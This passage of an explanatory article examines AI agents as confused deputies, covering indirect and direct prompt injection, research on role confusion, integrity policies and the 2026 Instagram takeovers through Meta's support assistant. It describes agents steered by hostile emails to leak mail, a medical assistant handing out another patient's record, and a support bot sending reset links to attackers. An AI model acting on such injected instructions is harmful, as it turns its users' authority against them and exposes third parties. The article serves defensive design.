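# AI agents as confused deputies: how untrusted users and documents reach privileged systems

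## What does it mean for an AI agent to act as a confused deputy?

Security researchers call a program a confused deputy when a less privileged party induces it to misuse its authority. An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that the model can request actions through outside tools and read the results. Companies connect agents to mailboxes, customer records, code repositories and payment systems. The same agents read text from people nobody has vetted, such as email senders, people who write web pages and customers typing into a support window. A person who can steer the agent through such text can use the agent's access, which makes the agent a confused deputy.

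The term comes from a 1988 article about a compiler that overwrote a billing file. Programs that could fail in the same way have since become common. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. A growing share of those tools carry out actions.

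### The agent loop

A language model only takes in and produces text, so on its own it cannot open a mailbox or move money. The US standards agency NIST (2025) therefore describes an agent as the whole software system that repeatedly prompts a model, processes the output (for instance, by calling a function the model selected) and puts the result into the next prompt.

Suppose an office worker asks an agent to summarize recent emails on the progress of Project X and send the summary to the worker's manager. The task comes from Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, the paper that introduced FIDES, a Microsoft design for safer agents. A typical loop would handle it like this:

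1. The software places the user's message in a conversation, after the standing instructions that developers call the system message.
2. The software sends the conversation to the model, along with a description of each available tool. Here one tool reads mail and another sends it.
3. The model returns a tool call, which is a structured request that names the mail-reading tool and supplies its arguments.
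4. The software fetches the emails and adds their text to the conversation.
5. The software sends the longer conversation to the model. The model now returns a second tool call, with a summary as the message and the manager as the recipient.
6. The software sends the email, adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again. This time the model replies in plain words, and the loop ends.

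At step 3, the model's input contains only text from the developer and the user. By step 5, when the model produces the request to send mail, its input also includes everything the senders wrote in those emails.

The surrounding software executes each call. As Anthropic puts it in its developer documentation page *How tool use works*, "The model never runs anything on its own." The developer's application runs most tools, and Anthropic's servers run a few, such as web search. Either way, an ordinary program receives the request and can either carry it out or refuse it. An email therefore goes to the wrong person only if the model produces a bad request and the program carries it out, and a defence can target either failure. Surapani and colleagues argue for checking each call when it is made, because permission that an operator grants once, when the agent starts, covers requests that nobody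 has yet seen.

A line of notation from Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, shows how outside text gets its hold on later steps. They write the agent's action at step *t* as a sample from the model *f*:

*a*ₜ ~ *f*( · | *p*, *Tr*ₜ₋₁, *M*ₜ)

Here *p* is the user's request, *Tr*ₜ₋₁ is the record of all earlier actions and their results, and *M*ₜ is whatever the agent has stored from earlier sessions. A stranger's email enters *Tr* as soon as the mail tool returns it. From then on it helps determine every further action, including those unrelated to reading mail. Real systems attach a role to each message, such as "user" or "tool", but Costa and colleagues note that the software joins the messages into a single string before the model processes them.

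### The parties and what each may do

The *operator* is the organisation that deploys the agent. It chooses the model, connects the tools, supplies the credentials and writes the system message. Anthropic uses the word in nearly this sense, for the businesses that build on its models, and distinguishes them from end users. The *user* sets the task. The tools connect the agent to internal systems that trust it, such as a mail server or a personnel database. These systems typically check the agent's credential but don't have access to the conversation that led to a request.

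Outsiders reach the agent either by writing to it directly, as a customer does with a company's support assistant, or by writing a document, web page or email that the agent later reads while working for someone else.

*Authority* is what a program can make happen, using its own permissions or those someone has lent to it. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines it more narrowly, as a subject's ability to access a resource. Most of an agent's authority is lent to it. *DelegateGuard* (2026), a proposal for limiting what agents may do with a delegated task, starts by observing that a user who delegates work also hands over authority, which is less visible than the work. The user in the example is thinking about a summary, but also gives the agent free access to a mailbox.

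A *trust boundary* is the line at which data or requests from a less trusted party enter a more trusted system. Its position depends on the deployment. Costa and colleagues trust the user and the system message, and assume that attacks arrive through the data that tools fetch. That suits an assistant for employees, but on a public website the user is a stranger, so chat messages also cross the trust boundary.

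The important boundary is easy to overlook with email. Anyone can send a message to a company address, and the message does nothing while it sits in the inbox. It crosses the boundary later, when the mail tool copies its text into the conversation. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat an inbox as both a resource that needs protection and a source of hostile text.

The *integrity* of data concerns who may have influenced it, and its *confidentiality* concerns who may read it. These properties vary independently. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a search of a corporate database returns trusted, secret information, while a search of the public web returns untrusted, public information.

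### The compiler and the billing file

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can execute. They could also name a file for the compiler to write debugging information into.

To collect statistics on which language features people used, Tymshare's engineers changed the compiler to record them in a file called STAT, in a system directory called SYSX. Customers were not supposed to write to that directory, so the engineers gave the compiler a special permission, the "home files license", which let it write to files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL.

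A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to write debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file for writing, and the operating system allowed it because the compiler held a licence for that directory. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy spends much of the article on what was to blame, and finds a problem with each obvious fix. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but that directory had not been named when the programmers wrote the code, and someone with legitimate access might want output there. It could refuse to write to BILL in particular, but then somebody would have to revise the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared.

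The code that wrote the debugging output was originally correct. By Hardy's account, it became wrong when the engineers added the licence, without anyone changing that code. To foresee the problem, an engineer would have had to re-examine every place where the compiler wrote a file. Attempts to patch the rules made them worse, because each new permission opened holes in programs that had been secure and each new restriction broke programs that had worked. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for a program to open a file, they took fourteen boolean operators.

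Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority: the customer who ran it and its licence. It was supposed to use the customer's authority to write the debugging output and the licence's to write the statistics. But it had no way to specify which to use, because a request to open a file contained only the file's name. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two, and programs also needed permission to use things other than files. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, which are references that both name a resource and grant permission to use it.

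The compiler had *ambient authority*, which is permission that applies to whatever a program names, no matter who supplied the name. Most everyday computing works this way. When a program on a desktop computer opens a file by name, the operating system checks the rights of the account that started the program. Miller and colleagues trace the weakness to the separation of naming from permission. The customer could name the billing file without having any right to it, because the right came from the compiler.

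### The same fault in a mailbox

Suppose an attacker wrote one of the emails about Project X and included a request to send a private message from the user's mailbox to an address outside the company. The user didn't ask for this, but if the model's next tool call follows the attacker's request, the software sends the message with the user's permissions.

| Hardy's compiler | The email agent |
|---|---|
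| The compiler, which writes files for customers | The agent, which reads and sends mail for the user |
| The customer who typed the name of the billing file | The attacker who wrote one of the emails |
| The name of the billing file | The outside address and the choice of message to send |
| The licence to write in the system directory | Access to the mailbox and to outgoing mail |
| Statistics, the purpose of the licence | A report to the manager, the purpose of the access |
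| The operating system, which checked the licence | The mail server, which checks the agent's credential |
| Lost billing records | A private message in the attacker's hands |

As at Tymshare, the flaw can also appear when a program is granted a new permission. An operator might first release an agent that only reads mail and shows the user a summary. A hostile email could distort that summary, but it could not make the agent send anything. Once the operator adds a tool for sending mail, strangers can give the agent orders by email, even though the code for reading mail hasn't changed.

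Like the compiler, the agent can't easily indicate whose intention it is carrying out. A call to an ordinary mail tool has fields for the recipient and the message, but none for the person who wanted the message sent. The summary for the manager and the leak to the attacker therefore go out as requests of the same form, under the same credential.

The analogy with Hardy's compiler is imperfect, and the differences make the agent's position worse. Hardy's customer ran the compiler himself, whereas the attacker leaves the user to run the agent and suffer the harm. The customer could also influence only the file name he gave the compiler. An email that the agent was only meant to summarize can affect which tool the model requests, with which arguments and how many times, because models can't reliably separate instructions from data. This puts everything the agent's tools can do within the attacker's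 reach.

David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, that engineers can repair the flaw in a classical confused deputy, but that a language model is "inherently confusable". He recommends that designers limit the damage with safeguards outside the model. But the program that executes the model's calls is ordinary software, open to the same kinds of repair as Tymshare's.

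The attack on the mailbox breaks integrity and then confidentiality. Low-integrity text determines an action, and that action sends confidential text to someone with no right to it. Either failure can happen alone. A hostile email might cause the agent to tell the manager that Project X is on schedule when it is not, without leaking any secret. An agent might also misread a harmless request and send a private message to the wrong colleague, without any attacker involved. Costa and colleagues point out that models make such mistakes even when all the data is trustworthy.

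### Talking to the agent and planting text for it

Researchers call the attack in the mailbox *indirect prompt injection*. A prompt is the text that a model receives, and NIST defines prompt injection as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt built by a more trusted party. In *direct* prompt injection, the attacker uses the system and types in the hostile text. In the indirect form, the attacker controls something the system reads, such as a web page or a message, and often harms the person using the system. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form. According to the paper, researchers had until then assumed that the person prompting the model was the attacker. The paper lists several delivery routes: text on a public page that a search will find, an email sent to the victim, and text that victims copy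 from a website and paste into a chat.

The security firm Quarkslab demonstrated the direct case with a small medical assistant it built for patients, using a model from 2024. A logged-in patient asked for another patient's record, and the assistant supplied it. The hostile text came from the patient, and the assistant acted on it using the application's access to the whole database. Nothing checked whether the record belonged to the person asking. A stricter system message stopped the plain request, but not the same request when it came from a planted document. The fix that worked was a check in the tool that compared the requested record with the identity in the patient's login session.

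Not all instructions from outsiders are attacks. In an example from Siu and colleagues, a user tells a cooking agent to follow a recipe from the web. The recipe's writer has no authority over the agent, yet the agent should obey when the recipe gives an oven temperature. Siu and colleagues therefore count an instruction as indirect injection only if it comes from a source that the system has not authenticated and the resulting action does not serve the user's objective. A filter that removed every command from outside text would also remove instructions the user needs, such as the recipe's steps.

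Writers disagree about which of these cases Hardy's term covers. Siu and colleagues use "confused deputy" only when a user obtains something through an agent that the agent is permitted to access but the user is not. For example, an employee without access to the personnel database might ask an agent with access to list everyone's salary. The attack on the mailbox falls outside this definition because the user is allowed to read and send that mail. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), an analysis of multi-agent systems, uses the term more broadly, for any agent whose legitimate authority an attacker exploits through injected content. Surapani and colleagues also treat prompt injection as a form of the confused deputy problem.

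The broad usage fits Hardy's story better. In both the salary case and the mailbox case, the party who chose the action had no right to it, but the program that performed it did. The narrow definition is still useful because it separates cases that need different checks. The tool can stop the salary request by checking whether the user may see the data. The same kind of check would let the hostile email's request through, because the user may send mail to any address. To catch that request, the system has to know where it came from, and the mail server in the example has only the agent's valid credential. Surapani and colleagues describe a need for two records, one of who delegated authority to whom and one of where each piece of content originated, with both consulted before a tool runs.

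## Why can untrusted text take over the agent's authority?

An email from a stranger can redirect an agent because of four facts about how companies build agents today:

1. The model receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments that it processes.
2. Nothing inside the model enforces a boundary between the instructions and the data.
3. The model's tool calls depend on the whole sequence.
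4. The systems that receive those calls check the agent's identity, but not where the request originated.

If all four premises are true, anyone who can write into the sequence may be able to direct the agent's authority. Models often ignore planted instructions, but nothing forces them to. A designer can prevent this takeover by making any one of the premises false.

### One sequence of tokens

A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, point out that this conversion does not depend on who wrote the token. The word "send" has the same embedding in the operator's system message as in a stranger's email. They compared a collection of system messages with 50,000 user messages and found that 61.5% to 82.3% of the distinct tokens in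 the system messages also appeared in the user messages, depending on how the model splits words.

The model then combines the embeddings through *attention*, a calculation in which each position in the sequence draws information from earlier positions. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, write the strength of the link between tokens *i* and *j* as

*a*ᵢⱼ = *h*ᵢᵀ*h*ⱼ / √*d*

Here *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ are the model's current representations of the two tokens, and *d* is the number of values in each. The formula has no term for who supplied either token. Any information about a token's source must be in *h*, which the model computes from the text.

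The role tags that developers attach to messages don't solve this, because the tags are tokens too, and Pant and colleagues warn that attackers can copy them. Attackers may not even need to, because Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that a text's style can outweigh its tag. They trained simple classifiers to estimate, from a model's internal state, which role the model assigns to each token. The training data wrapped identical web text in each of five tags, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. They then tagged users' messages from 200 real conversations as tool output. Across four open models, the classifiers still gave the text an average probability of 76% to 88% of being the user's, and at most 20% of being a tool's.

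Attacks succeed more often when this misreading is stronger. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, Ye and colleagues succeeded 2% of the time when the planted command registered least strongly as the user's words, and 70% of the time when it registered most strongly. The four models tested had 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the largest commercial models may be better at telling roles apart.

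The untrusted text also reaches the calculation that produces tool calls. Pant and colleagues split the result of attention, at the positions where the model forms its output, into two sums:

Σ(trusted *j*) *α*ⱼ*v*ⱼ + Σ(untrusted *j*) *α*ⱼ*v*ⱼ

Each *v*ⱼ is the information that token *j* contributes, and each *α*ⱼ is its weight. If every untrusted weight were zero, the attacker's email would have no influence, but the model couldn't summarize the email either, because the content the user wants and the command the attacker planted both affect the output through these weights.

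The last premise concerns the systems behind the tools. Surapani and colleagues distinguish *authentication*, which establishes who is making a request, from *authorization*, which decides whether that party may take the requested action. A mail server that checks only the agent's credential authenticates the agent but doesn't verify that the user wanted the message sent.

### Why the cure for SQL injection doesn't carry over

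Engineers have dealt with a similar confusion before, in SQL injection. SQL is a language for querying databases. Suppose a website looks up an order by inserting whatever a visitor typed into an SQL query. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL may change the query, and the database will run the altered version.

Developers prevent this with a *parameterised query*. The developer writes the query with a slot for the visitor's text, and the database works out the query's structure before it fills the slot. The database then treats anything the visitor types as a value, never as a command, so nobody has to recognise hostile input.

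Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, find the same pattern in other old attacks. In a buffer overflow, an attacker's data spills into the part of memory that controls a program, and engineers responded with bounds checks and memory that the processor cannot run as code. In cross-site scripting, a visitor's text runs as code on a web page, and engineers responded by encoding the text before displaying it. In each case, detecting bad input was not enough, and engineers made progress by changing the system's structure.

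Language models lack the structure needed to separate instructions from data. As Narisetty and colleagues explain, SQL has a formal grammar, so a database can tell code from data. Ordinary language has no grammar that separates commands from information, and developers train models to follow instructions written in it. A more basic reason, according to David C of the National Cyber Security Centre, is that a model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far, so it has no stage at which the instructions are fixed and it is only filling in data. A database can also store a visitor's text without interpreting it, whereas a model has to interpret an email to summarize it.

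Researchers have tried to build the missing separation into the model. *ASIDE* (2025) gives instructions and data different embeddings. Zhang and colleagues have the application label each token with one of four origins, ranging from the operator to outside content. They then add a learned term for those labels to the attention formula. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses learned gates that multiply the model's attention to untrusted tokens by a number between 0 and 1.

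These designs prevent an attacker who controls only the text from changing its label, because the application attaches the label separately. But the model still has to learn how to treat the label. A gate set at 0.1 reduces an email's influence without eliminating it, and a gate closed everywhere would stop the model from reading the email. With a parameterised query, by contrast, the database itself keeps data separate from commands.

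David C therefore considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous, because it encourages developers to wait for a fix that may never come. He also expects a wave of breaches like the one SQL injection caused if companies put language models into most of their applications without designing for prompt injection. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already used SQL but few had protected themselves. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims of that period.

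### Where Hardy's compiler stops being a guide

Hardy's preferred cure, capabilities, helps clarify David C's distinction between classical confused deputies and "inherently confusable" models. The compiler would use its own capability to write to the statistics file and one supplied by the customer to write the debugging output. A customer with no right to the billing file therefore could not make the compiler overwrite it.

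This works because the compiler's code is fixed. Even when the compiler overwrote the billing records, it was doing its usual job, but with the wrong permission. Once engineers tied each permission to its task, they could rely on the code to use each one properly.

An agent steered by untrusted text may take up a different task altogether. Even if the email agent holds separate capabilities for reading the mailbox and for writing to the manager, a hostile email can still influence which capabilities it uses, when it uses them and what it sends. *Silent Egress* (2026), a study of agents that leak data after reading web pages, distinguishes this from the traditional confused deputy problem. There, it is unclear which *principal* (the party for whom a program acts) the deputy is serving, whereas with an agent the uncertainty is about what the principal intended.

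Restricting the agent's permissions therefore has a limited effect. Suppose an operator allows the agent only to read mail about Project X and write to the manager. The attacker can no longer make the agent send a private message to an outside address, which is a substantial gain. But the hostile email can still distort the report to the manager. If the user's job includes writing to clients, the operator will also have to allow outside addresses, and the leak becomes possible again. *Kairos* (2026), a proposal for monitoring agents from outside, makes the same point about sandboxes, which confine a program to a restricted environment. A sandbox limits what the agent can affect, but not how it uses the access it has.

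Tighter permissions still reduce the damage, and David C advises designers to assume that an attacker who can steer the model has direct access to its tools. He argues that if a system can't tolerate the risk that remains after other safeguards, it may be a poor use for a language model. He also recommends logging failed tool calls, because attackers will probably need several attempts and the early ones may reveal the attack.

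### Letting privileges fall

A more direct way to deal with the steering is a rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. David C takes this rule from an online discussion between Baibhav Bista and Simon Willison, the developer who named prompt injection in 2022. Nobody has to decide whether the text is hostile, because even if the writer now controls the model, they gain no privileges they didn't already have.

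The idea has an ancestor in the work of Ken Biba, who proposed three policies in 1977 for protecting data from improper changes. Each policy assigns an integrity level to every program and every piece of data. The computer scientist Bill Young explains in his lecture notes, *Modeling Integrity*, that people who refer to "the Biba model" usually mean the policy called strict integrity. If *i* stands for the integrity level, it has two main rules:

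- A program *s* may read an object *o* only if *i*(*s*) ≤ *i*(*o*).
- A program *s* may write to an object *o* only if *i*(*o*) ≤ *i*(*s*).

Under strict integrity, a highly trusted program can't read less trustworthy data, and a less trusted program can't alter highly trusted data. An email agent under this policy couldn't open a stranger's message while it held the user's privileges.

The rule about falling privileges is closer to another of Biba's policies, the *low-water mark*, which lets a program read anything but lowers the program to the level of the least trustworthy thing it has read. The program still may not write to higher levels. Narisetty and colleagues apply this policy to agents by barring a model that has read untrusted data from authorizing actions that require high integrity. *ClawMMU* (2026), a design for agents' long-term memory, extends the policy to stored notes by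 giving each note the lowest authority among its sources. Otherwise an agent could save the contents of a hostile email as a note and act on the note the next day with full privileges.

In the Project X example, the agent starts with the user's privileges and calls the mail-reading tool, which returns a message from a stranger among the others. A stranger isn't allowed to read the user's mailbox or send mail from the user's account, so the agent loses both privileges. This blocks the attempt to leak a private message, but it also blocks the report to the manager. If the tool returns messages a few at a time, the agent can't fetch the next batch. The agent doesn't regain its privileges later in the conversation, and a harmless newsletter from outside the company triggers the same loss as an attack.

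The agent can still show its summary to the user, who can check and send it. An operator might also loosen the rule by treating all colleagues as trusted, so that the agent keeps its privileges as long as it reads only internal mail. Neither option helps when outside text is supposed to cause an action. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to read an email and add any meeting it requests to the calendar. The sender has no right to edit that calendar, but the user wants the sender's text to change it.

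An agent that operates a computer through its screen sees trusted buttons next to comments from strangers. According to *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026), treating the whole screen as untrusted would preserve integrity but make the agent useless. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) observes that programming agents have to change their plans when a tool returns an error. That error message is also outside text. The Record reports that David C highlighted a solution proposed on social media, and that its proposer acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

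The usual response is *endorsement*, a deliberate decision to treat untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose. For example, the agent asks the user to approve the meeting before adding it. Narisetty and colleagues warn that people who receive many such requests stop reading them carefully, and that an attacker can try to deceive the person as well as the model. They consider the deepest open problem in the area to be which of these tasks can be secured at all.

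### Could a better model learn the difference?

Given these drawbacks, one alternative to changing the permissions is to wait for models that can tell a user's instructions from a stranger's. Some evidence suggests that models can learn this. Pant and colleagues compared one small model's internal representations of system messages and user messages, and found them easier to tell apart in the middle layers than at the input, although they never separated completely. In a small trial with five known attack techniques, both models they tested refused every harmful request.

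Their theoretical result concerns guarantees. Suppose an observer tries to tell from the model's internal representations whether a piece of text is trusted, and both kinds are equally common. The lowest achievable error rate is

*P* = ½(1 − *TV*)

where *TV*, a number between 0 and 1, measures how far the two sets of representations differ. The error is zero only if they never overlap. Pant and colleagues then add that untrusted text reaches the calculation that selects tool calls, and that training covers a finite number of phrasings while an attacker has a practically unlimited supply. Correct behaviour on the phrasings in training therefore can't guarantee correct behaviour on the rest.

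This result is weaker than a proof that every model can be successfully attacked, because a model might handle every possible email correctly without anyone being able to establish that it does. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) claims that some successful forgery always exists when a model learns the separation from content alone, but it only sketches a proof. The weaker result is enough for a designer who needs to know the worst case. It also does not rule out mechanisms outside the model, which Pant and colleagues explicitly exempt from their theorem.

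Training and better architecture can make attacks succeed much less often. In one test by Shilov and colleagues, learned gates cut the success rate of the strongest attacks from 97% to 10%. But the attacker chooses the text and can try again. If each hostile email had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who sent 100 would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts don't help an attacker get past a properly parameterised database query.

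Some decisions would remain hard even for an agent that perfectly understood what it read. Xiang and colleagues describe a programming agent that finds instructions to install a software package. The package appears relevant to the task, but someone has tampered with it. The agent can't decide just by knowing that the instructions came from a stranger, because programmers often need strangers' advice and frequently follow it without checking. Xiang and colleagues argue that such cases may need a person's judgement or the organisation's policy.

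## What goes wrong when outsiders talk directly to a privileged agent?

When a company puts an agent on its public help pages, strangers can talk directly to a program that has power over customers' accounts, without having to plant a document and wait for someone to read it. In spring 2026, attackers took over other people's Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant to send password resets to the attackers' own email addresses. The assistant acted with Meta's authority over the accounts, and nothing in the system checked that the addresses belonged to the account holders.

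### The Instagram takeovers

Meta (2026) launched the assistant widely in March, promising that it would resolve problems as well as answer questions. According to the announcement, it could reset passwords, update profile settings and manage privacy settings, among other things, though some of these functions were at first available only on Facebook. Meta's product page also lists changing a user's contact information and helping people regain access to an account. Meta had begun offering the assistant to people who could not log in, starting with some cases in the United States and Canada. Those people are the hardest to serve safely because they have no login session to show who they are.

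On 5 June Meta wrote to state attorneys general about the attacks. The Nebraska copy, *Incident Notification* (2026), explains that locked-out users could ask the recovery tool to email them a reset link. The system should have rejected email addresses not already associated with the account, but it sent links to them anyway. Whoever received a link could set a new password and then log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof such as a code sent to a phone.

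The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) put the number of people affected at 20,225, including 30 in Maine. This figure is closer to a maximum than a minimum. SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* explains that Meta counted users whose passwords someone had reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication and whose accounts an attacker had probably entered. Some of those people may have reset their own passwords. Some news reports nevertheless treated the figure as a minimum, including the first report on the filing, this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*.

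Reports give different start dates for the attacks, partly because they date different events. The Maine listing dates the breach to 17 April and Meta's discovery of it to 31 May. Quartz (2026), citing the news site 404 Media, traces talk of the flaw on Telegram back to March. March and 17 April can both be right if hackers discussed the flaw before the first takeover Meta could identify. The most prominent takeovers came at the end of May. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* dates them from Friday 29 May, while Krebs on Security (2026) describes the method spreading across several Telegram channels on Sunday 31 May.

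The end date is harder to settle. The Decoder reports an emergency fix on the Friday evening, two days before Meta says it discovered the problem. In its letter, Meta mentions no earlier fix and says it disabled the tool on the day it identified the attacks. On Monday 1 June a Meta spokesperson announced that the company had fixed the problem, but The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that more users lost access on Tuesday. A partial fix on Friday and a full shutdown on Sunday would explain most of this, but not Tuesday's losses, which may have involved another method.

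The Decoder also wrote that the attackers bypassed two-factor authentication. Meta's letter contradicts this. According to Krebs on Security, the hackers who published a video of the method also said it failed against accounts with two-factor authentication turned on. Meta and the hackers had little reason to coordinate their stories, so their agreement is fairly good evidence. Meta also disputes that anyone used this method to get into the Obama White House account, the best-known account in most reports, though it confirmed that someone had hacked it.

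Meta disabled the tool, cancelled the reset links the tool had generated, and made affected users prove their identity before logging in again. Before restoring the tool, Meta planned to change the recovery system so that it would start a reset only after comparing the supplied email address with the account's existing details. It also began reviewing similar recovery processes on its other platforms.

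### Where the missing check belonged

Sources disagree about what caused the takeovers, and each explanation suggests a different repair. The CyberSec Guru's *The Meta AI exploit* called the incident a classic confused deputy and said it looked like direct prompt injection. The Decoder also described it as prompt injection at its core. If so, better recognition of hostile messages might have prevented the takeovers.

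Simon Willison (2026) thought the case hardly qualified as prompt injection, but objected to connecting a support bot to a process that allowed account takeovers in a single request. The evidence supports his view. An attacker who asks for a reset at a new address may write exactly what a real owner would write after losing access to an old mailbox, so even a model that interpreted the message correctly could not identify the sender from the text.

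In its letter, Meta says the assistant "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blames "a bug in a separate code path" for the failure to verify the address. By this account, the missing check belonged in the recovery system, just before it sends a link. Meta had an interest in clearing its AI product, and it does not explain which steps the assistant handled and which the faulty code handled. But its explanation is consistent with the planned repair, which adds a check to the recovery system, with no mention of a change to the model.

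The assistant can still be called a confused deputy under Meta's explanation, since Hardy's compiler was also doing its usual job when it destroyed the billing records. The Instagram case even meets Siu and colleagues' narrow definition, because the attackers had no right of their own to the accounts.

Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* accepts that the assistant behaved as designed but still calls it a confused deputy, Hardy's term. The article proposes that before anyone changes an account's recovery address, software outside the model should confirm that the login session belongs to the account's owner.

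That check works for people who are logged in, but a locked-out owner has no session to inspect. Meta's planned check suits this case better. If the system sends reset links only to an address already on file, access to that mailbox serves as proof of ownership. The CyberSec Guru similarly recommended confirming through a contact the owner had already registered. An owner who has lost those contacts too will need some other proof, and the company may have to refuse people who can't supply it.

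In *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*, security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) doubted that a repair would be enough. He expected many other tactics to work and argued that "they cannot be blocked as a class", so chatbots are not trustworthy enough for the job. This is a strong objection to relying on the model to resist persuasion, as a company does when it lets the model judge whether a locked-out person's story is convincing. It is weaker against a recovery system that never sends a link to an unregistered address, since the attacker's wording does not affect that rule.

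Companies used to leave such judgements to their staff, so that part of the authorization disappeared when an agent took over the work. According to Stack Overflow's article, a support worker might have noticed a stranger redirecting a celebrity's recovery email and refused. But Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that attackers can also talk human support workers into giving them access.

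### Tools that take the model's word

Quarkslab's medical assistant shows the same kind of fault in a few lines of code. Patients had to log in before they could chat, so the application could identify each of them. But the tool that fetched medical records took a patient number as its only argument, which the model supplied based on the conversation, and passed it to the database without checking the login session.

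The database query was parameterised, which is the standard protection against SQL injection. This did not stop the attack, because the attacker supplied an ordinary patient number that belonged to someone else.

Quarkslab offered two fixes. One version of the tool still accepts a patient number but rejects the request if the number doesn't match the identity in the session. The other takes no patient number and always fetches the logged-in user's record, so the model can't request anyone else's. The second fix is simpler, but it suits only tools that handle a person's own data. An AI assistant for doctors must be able to specify a patient, so its tool would need to check which records the doctor may see.

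The repaired tool refused the request even when Quarkslab restored the original, weaker system message and repeated the attack with the planted document. Quarkslab built the application to demonstrate the flaw, so the test doesn't show how often real products have it.

The general remedy is to check the permissions of the person asking as well as those of the agent. Write *u* for the verified user, *a* for the action and *r* for the record or other resource. A system that looks only at the agent's credential decides a request by evaluating

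*allowed*(agent, *a*, *r*)

A safer system also requires

*allowed*(*u*, *a*, *r*)

The model may choose *a* and *r* on an attacker's instructions. It can't choose *u*, because that value never passes through the conversation. In practice the check has four steps:

1. The application verifies the user's identity at login and stores it in the session.
2. The model requests a tool call.
3. The application attaches the stored identity to the call.
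4. The tool, or the system behind it, looks up whether this user may take this action on this resource, and refuses if not.

The lookup has to happen on every call, because a user who is allowed to read an order might not be allowed to refund it. Stack Overflow's article also recommends short-lived credentials limited to one kind of task, so that a credential issued for summarizing support requests can't authorize a refund. For actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and account recovery, it calls for a person's approval or a fixed rule that the model can't override.

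The article also suggests recording the user, session and prompt behind each action. During the six weeks of Instagram takeovers, such a log might have shown the same privileged action recurring across unrelated accounts.

These precautions matter more as companies give public-facing agents control over money. According to the same article, Meta launched an agent for businesses in the week it disabled the recovery tool. The agent takes payments and connects to the online shop service Shopify.

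### Login proxies and the wrong client

A system can also mistake one program for another even when it has correctly identified the user. The Model Context Protocol's guidance uses Hardy's term, "confused deputy", for a fault of this kind in login software.

The fault involves OAuth, a standard that lets a person give one program access to their account on another service without revealing the password. The service normally shows a consent screen that names the program. If the person agrees, the service issues a code, which the program exchanges for an access token, the credential it uses from then on.

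Some servers built for the Model Context Protocol act as proxies between many client programs and one outside service. The proxy may send every program's requests to the service under the same client ID. When a user approves one request, the service may store a cookie in the user's browser so that the user doesn't have to approve again. If an attacker's program later starts a login through the same proxy in that browser, the service may skip the consent screen because that ID is already approved. The attacker's program can then get access that the user never agreed to give it.

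The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* traces the fault to the combination of a fixed client ID, consent cookies and dynamic registration, which lets new programs sign up with the proxy automatically. The protocol's 28 July 2026 version deprecates dynamic registration, but the guidance warns that the attack still applies.

Here the proxy is the confused deputy, and the attack does not require a language model to misread anything. The proxy fails to check whether the user agreed to give this particular client access. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Considerations* says that a proxy with a fixed ID must get the user's consent for each dynamically registered client before it forwards the request. In *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook*, Gupta describes doing this with a registry of the clients each user has approved, which the proxy checks before starting a login.

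The fault has turned up in commercial products. AuthZed, which sells authorization software, reports that Obsidian Security found a way around the consent step on a server run by the payments company Square. The flaw could have given an attacker access to merchants' profiles.

### When the requester is the right person

Checking identity doesn't help when an authorized user's agent reads hostile text, as in the Project X example. Suppose a doctor asks an assistant to summarize a document from outside the hospital, and text in the document leads the agent to open another patient's record. If that patient is also under the doctor's care, the session and permission will both be valid, and the tool will return the record. Quarkslab's repaired tool blocked the planted document's attack only because the requested record belonged to someone other than the logged-in patient.

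## What goes wrong when a planted document steers the agent?

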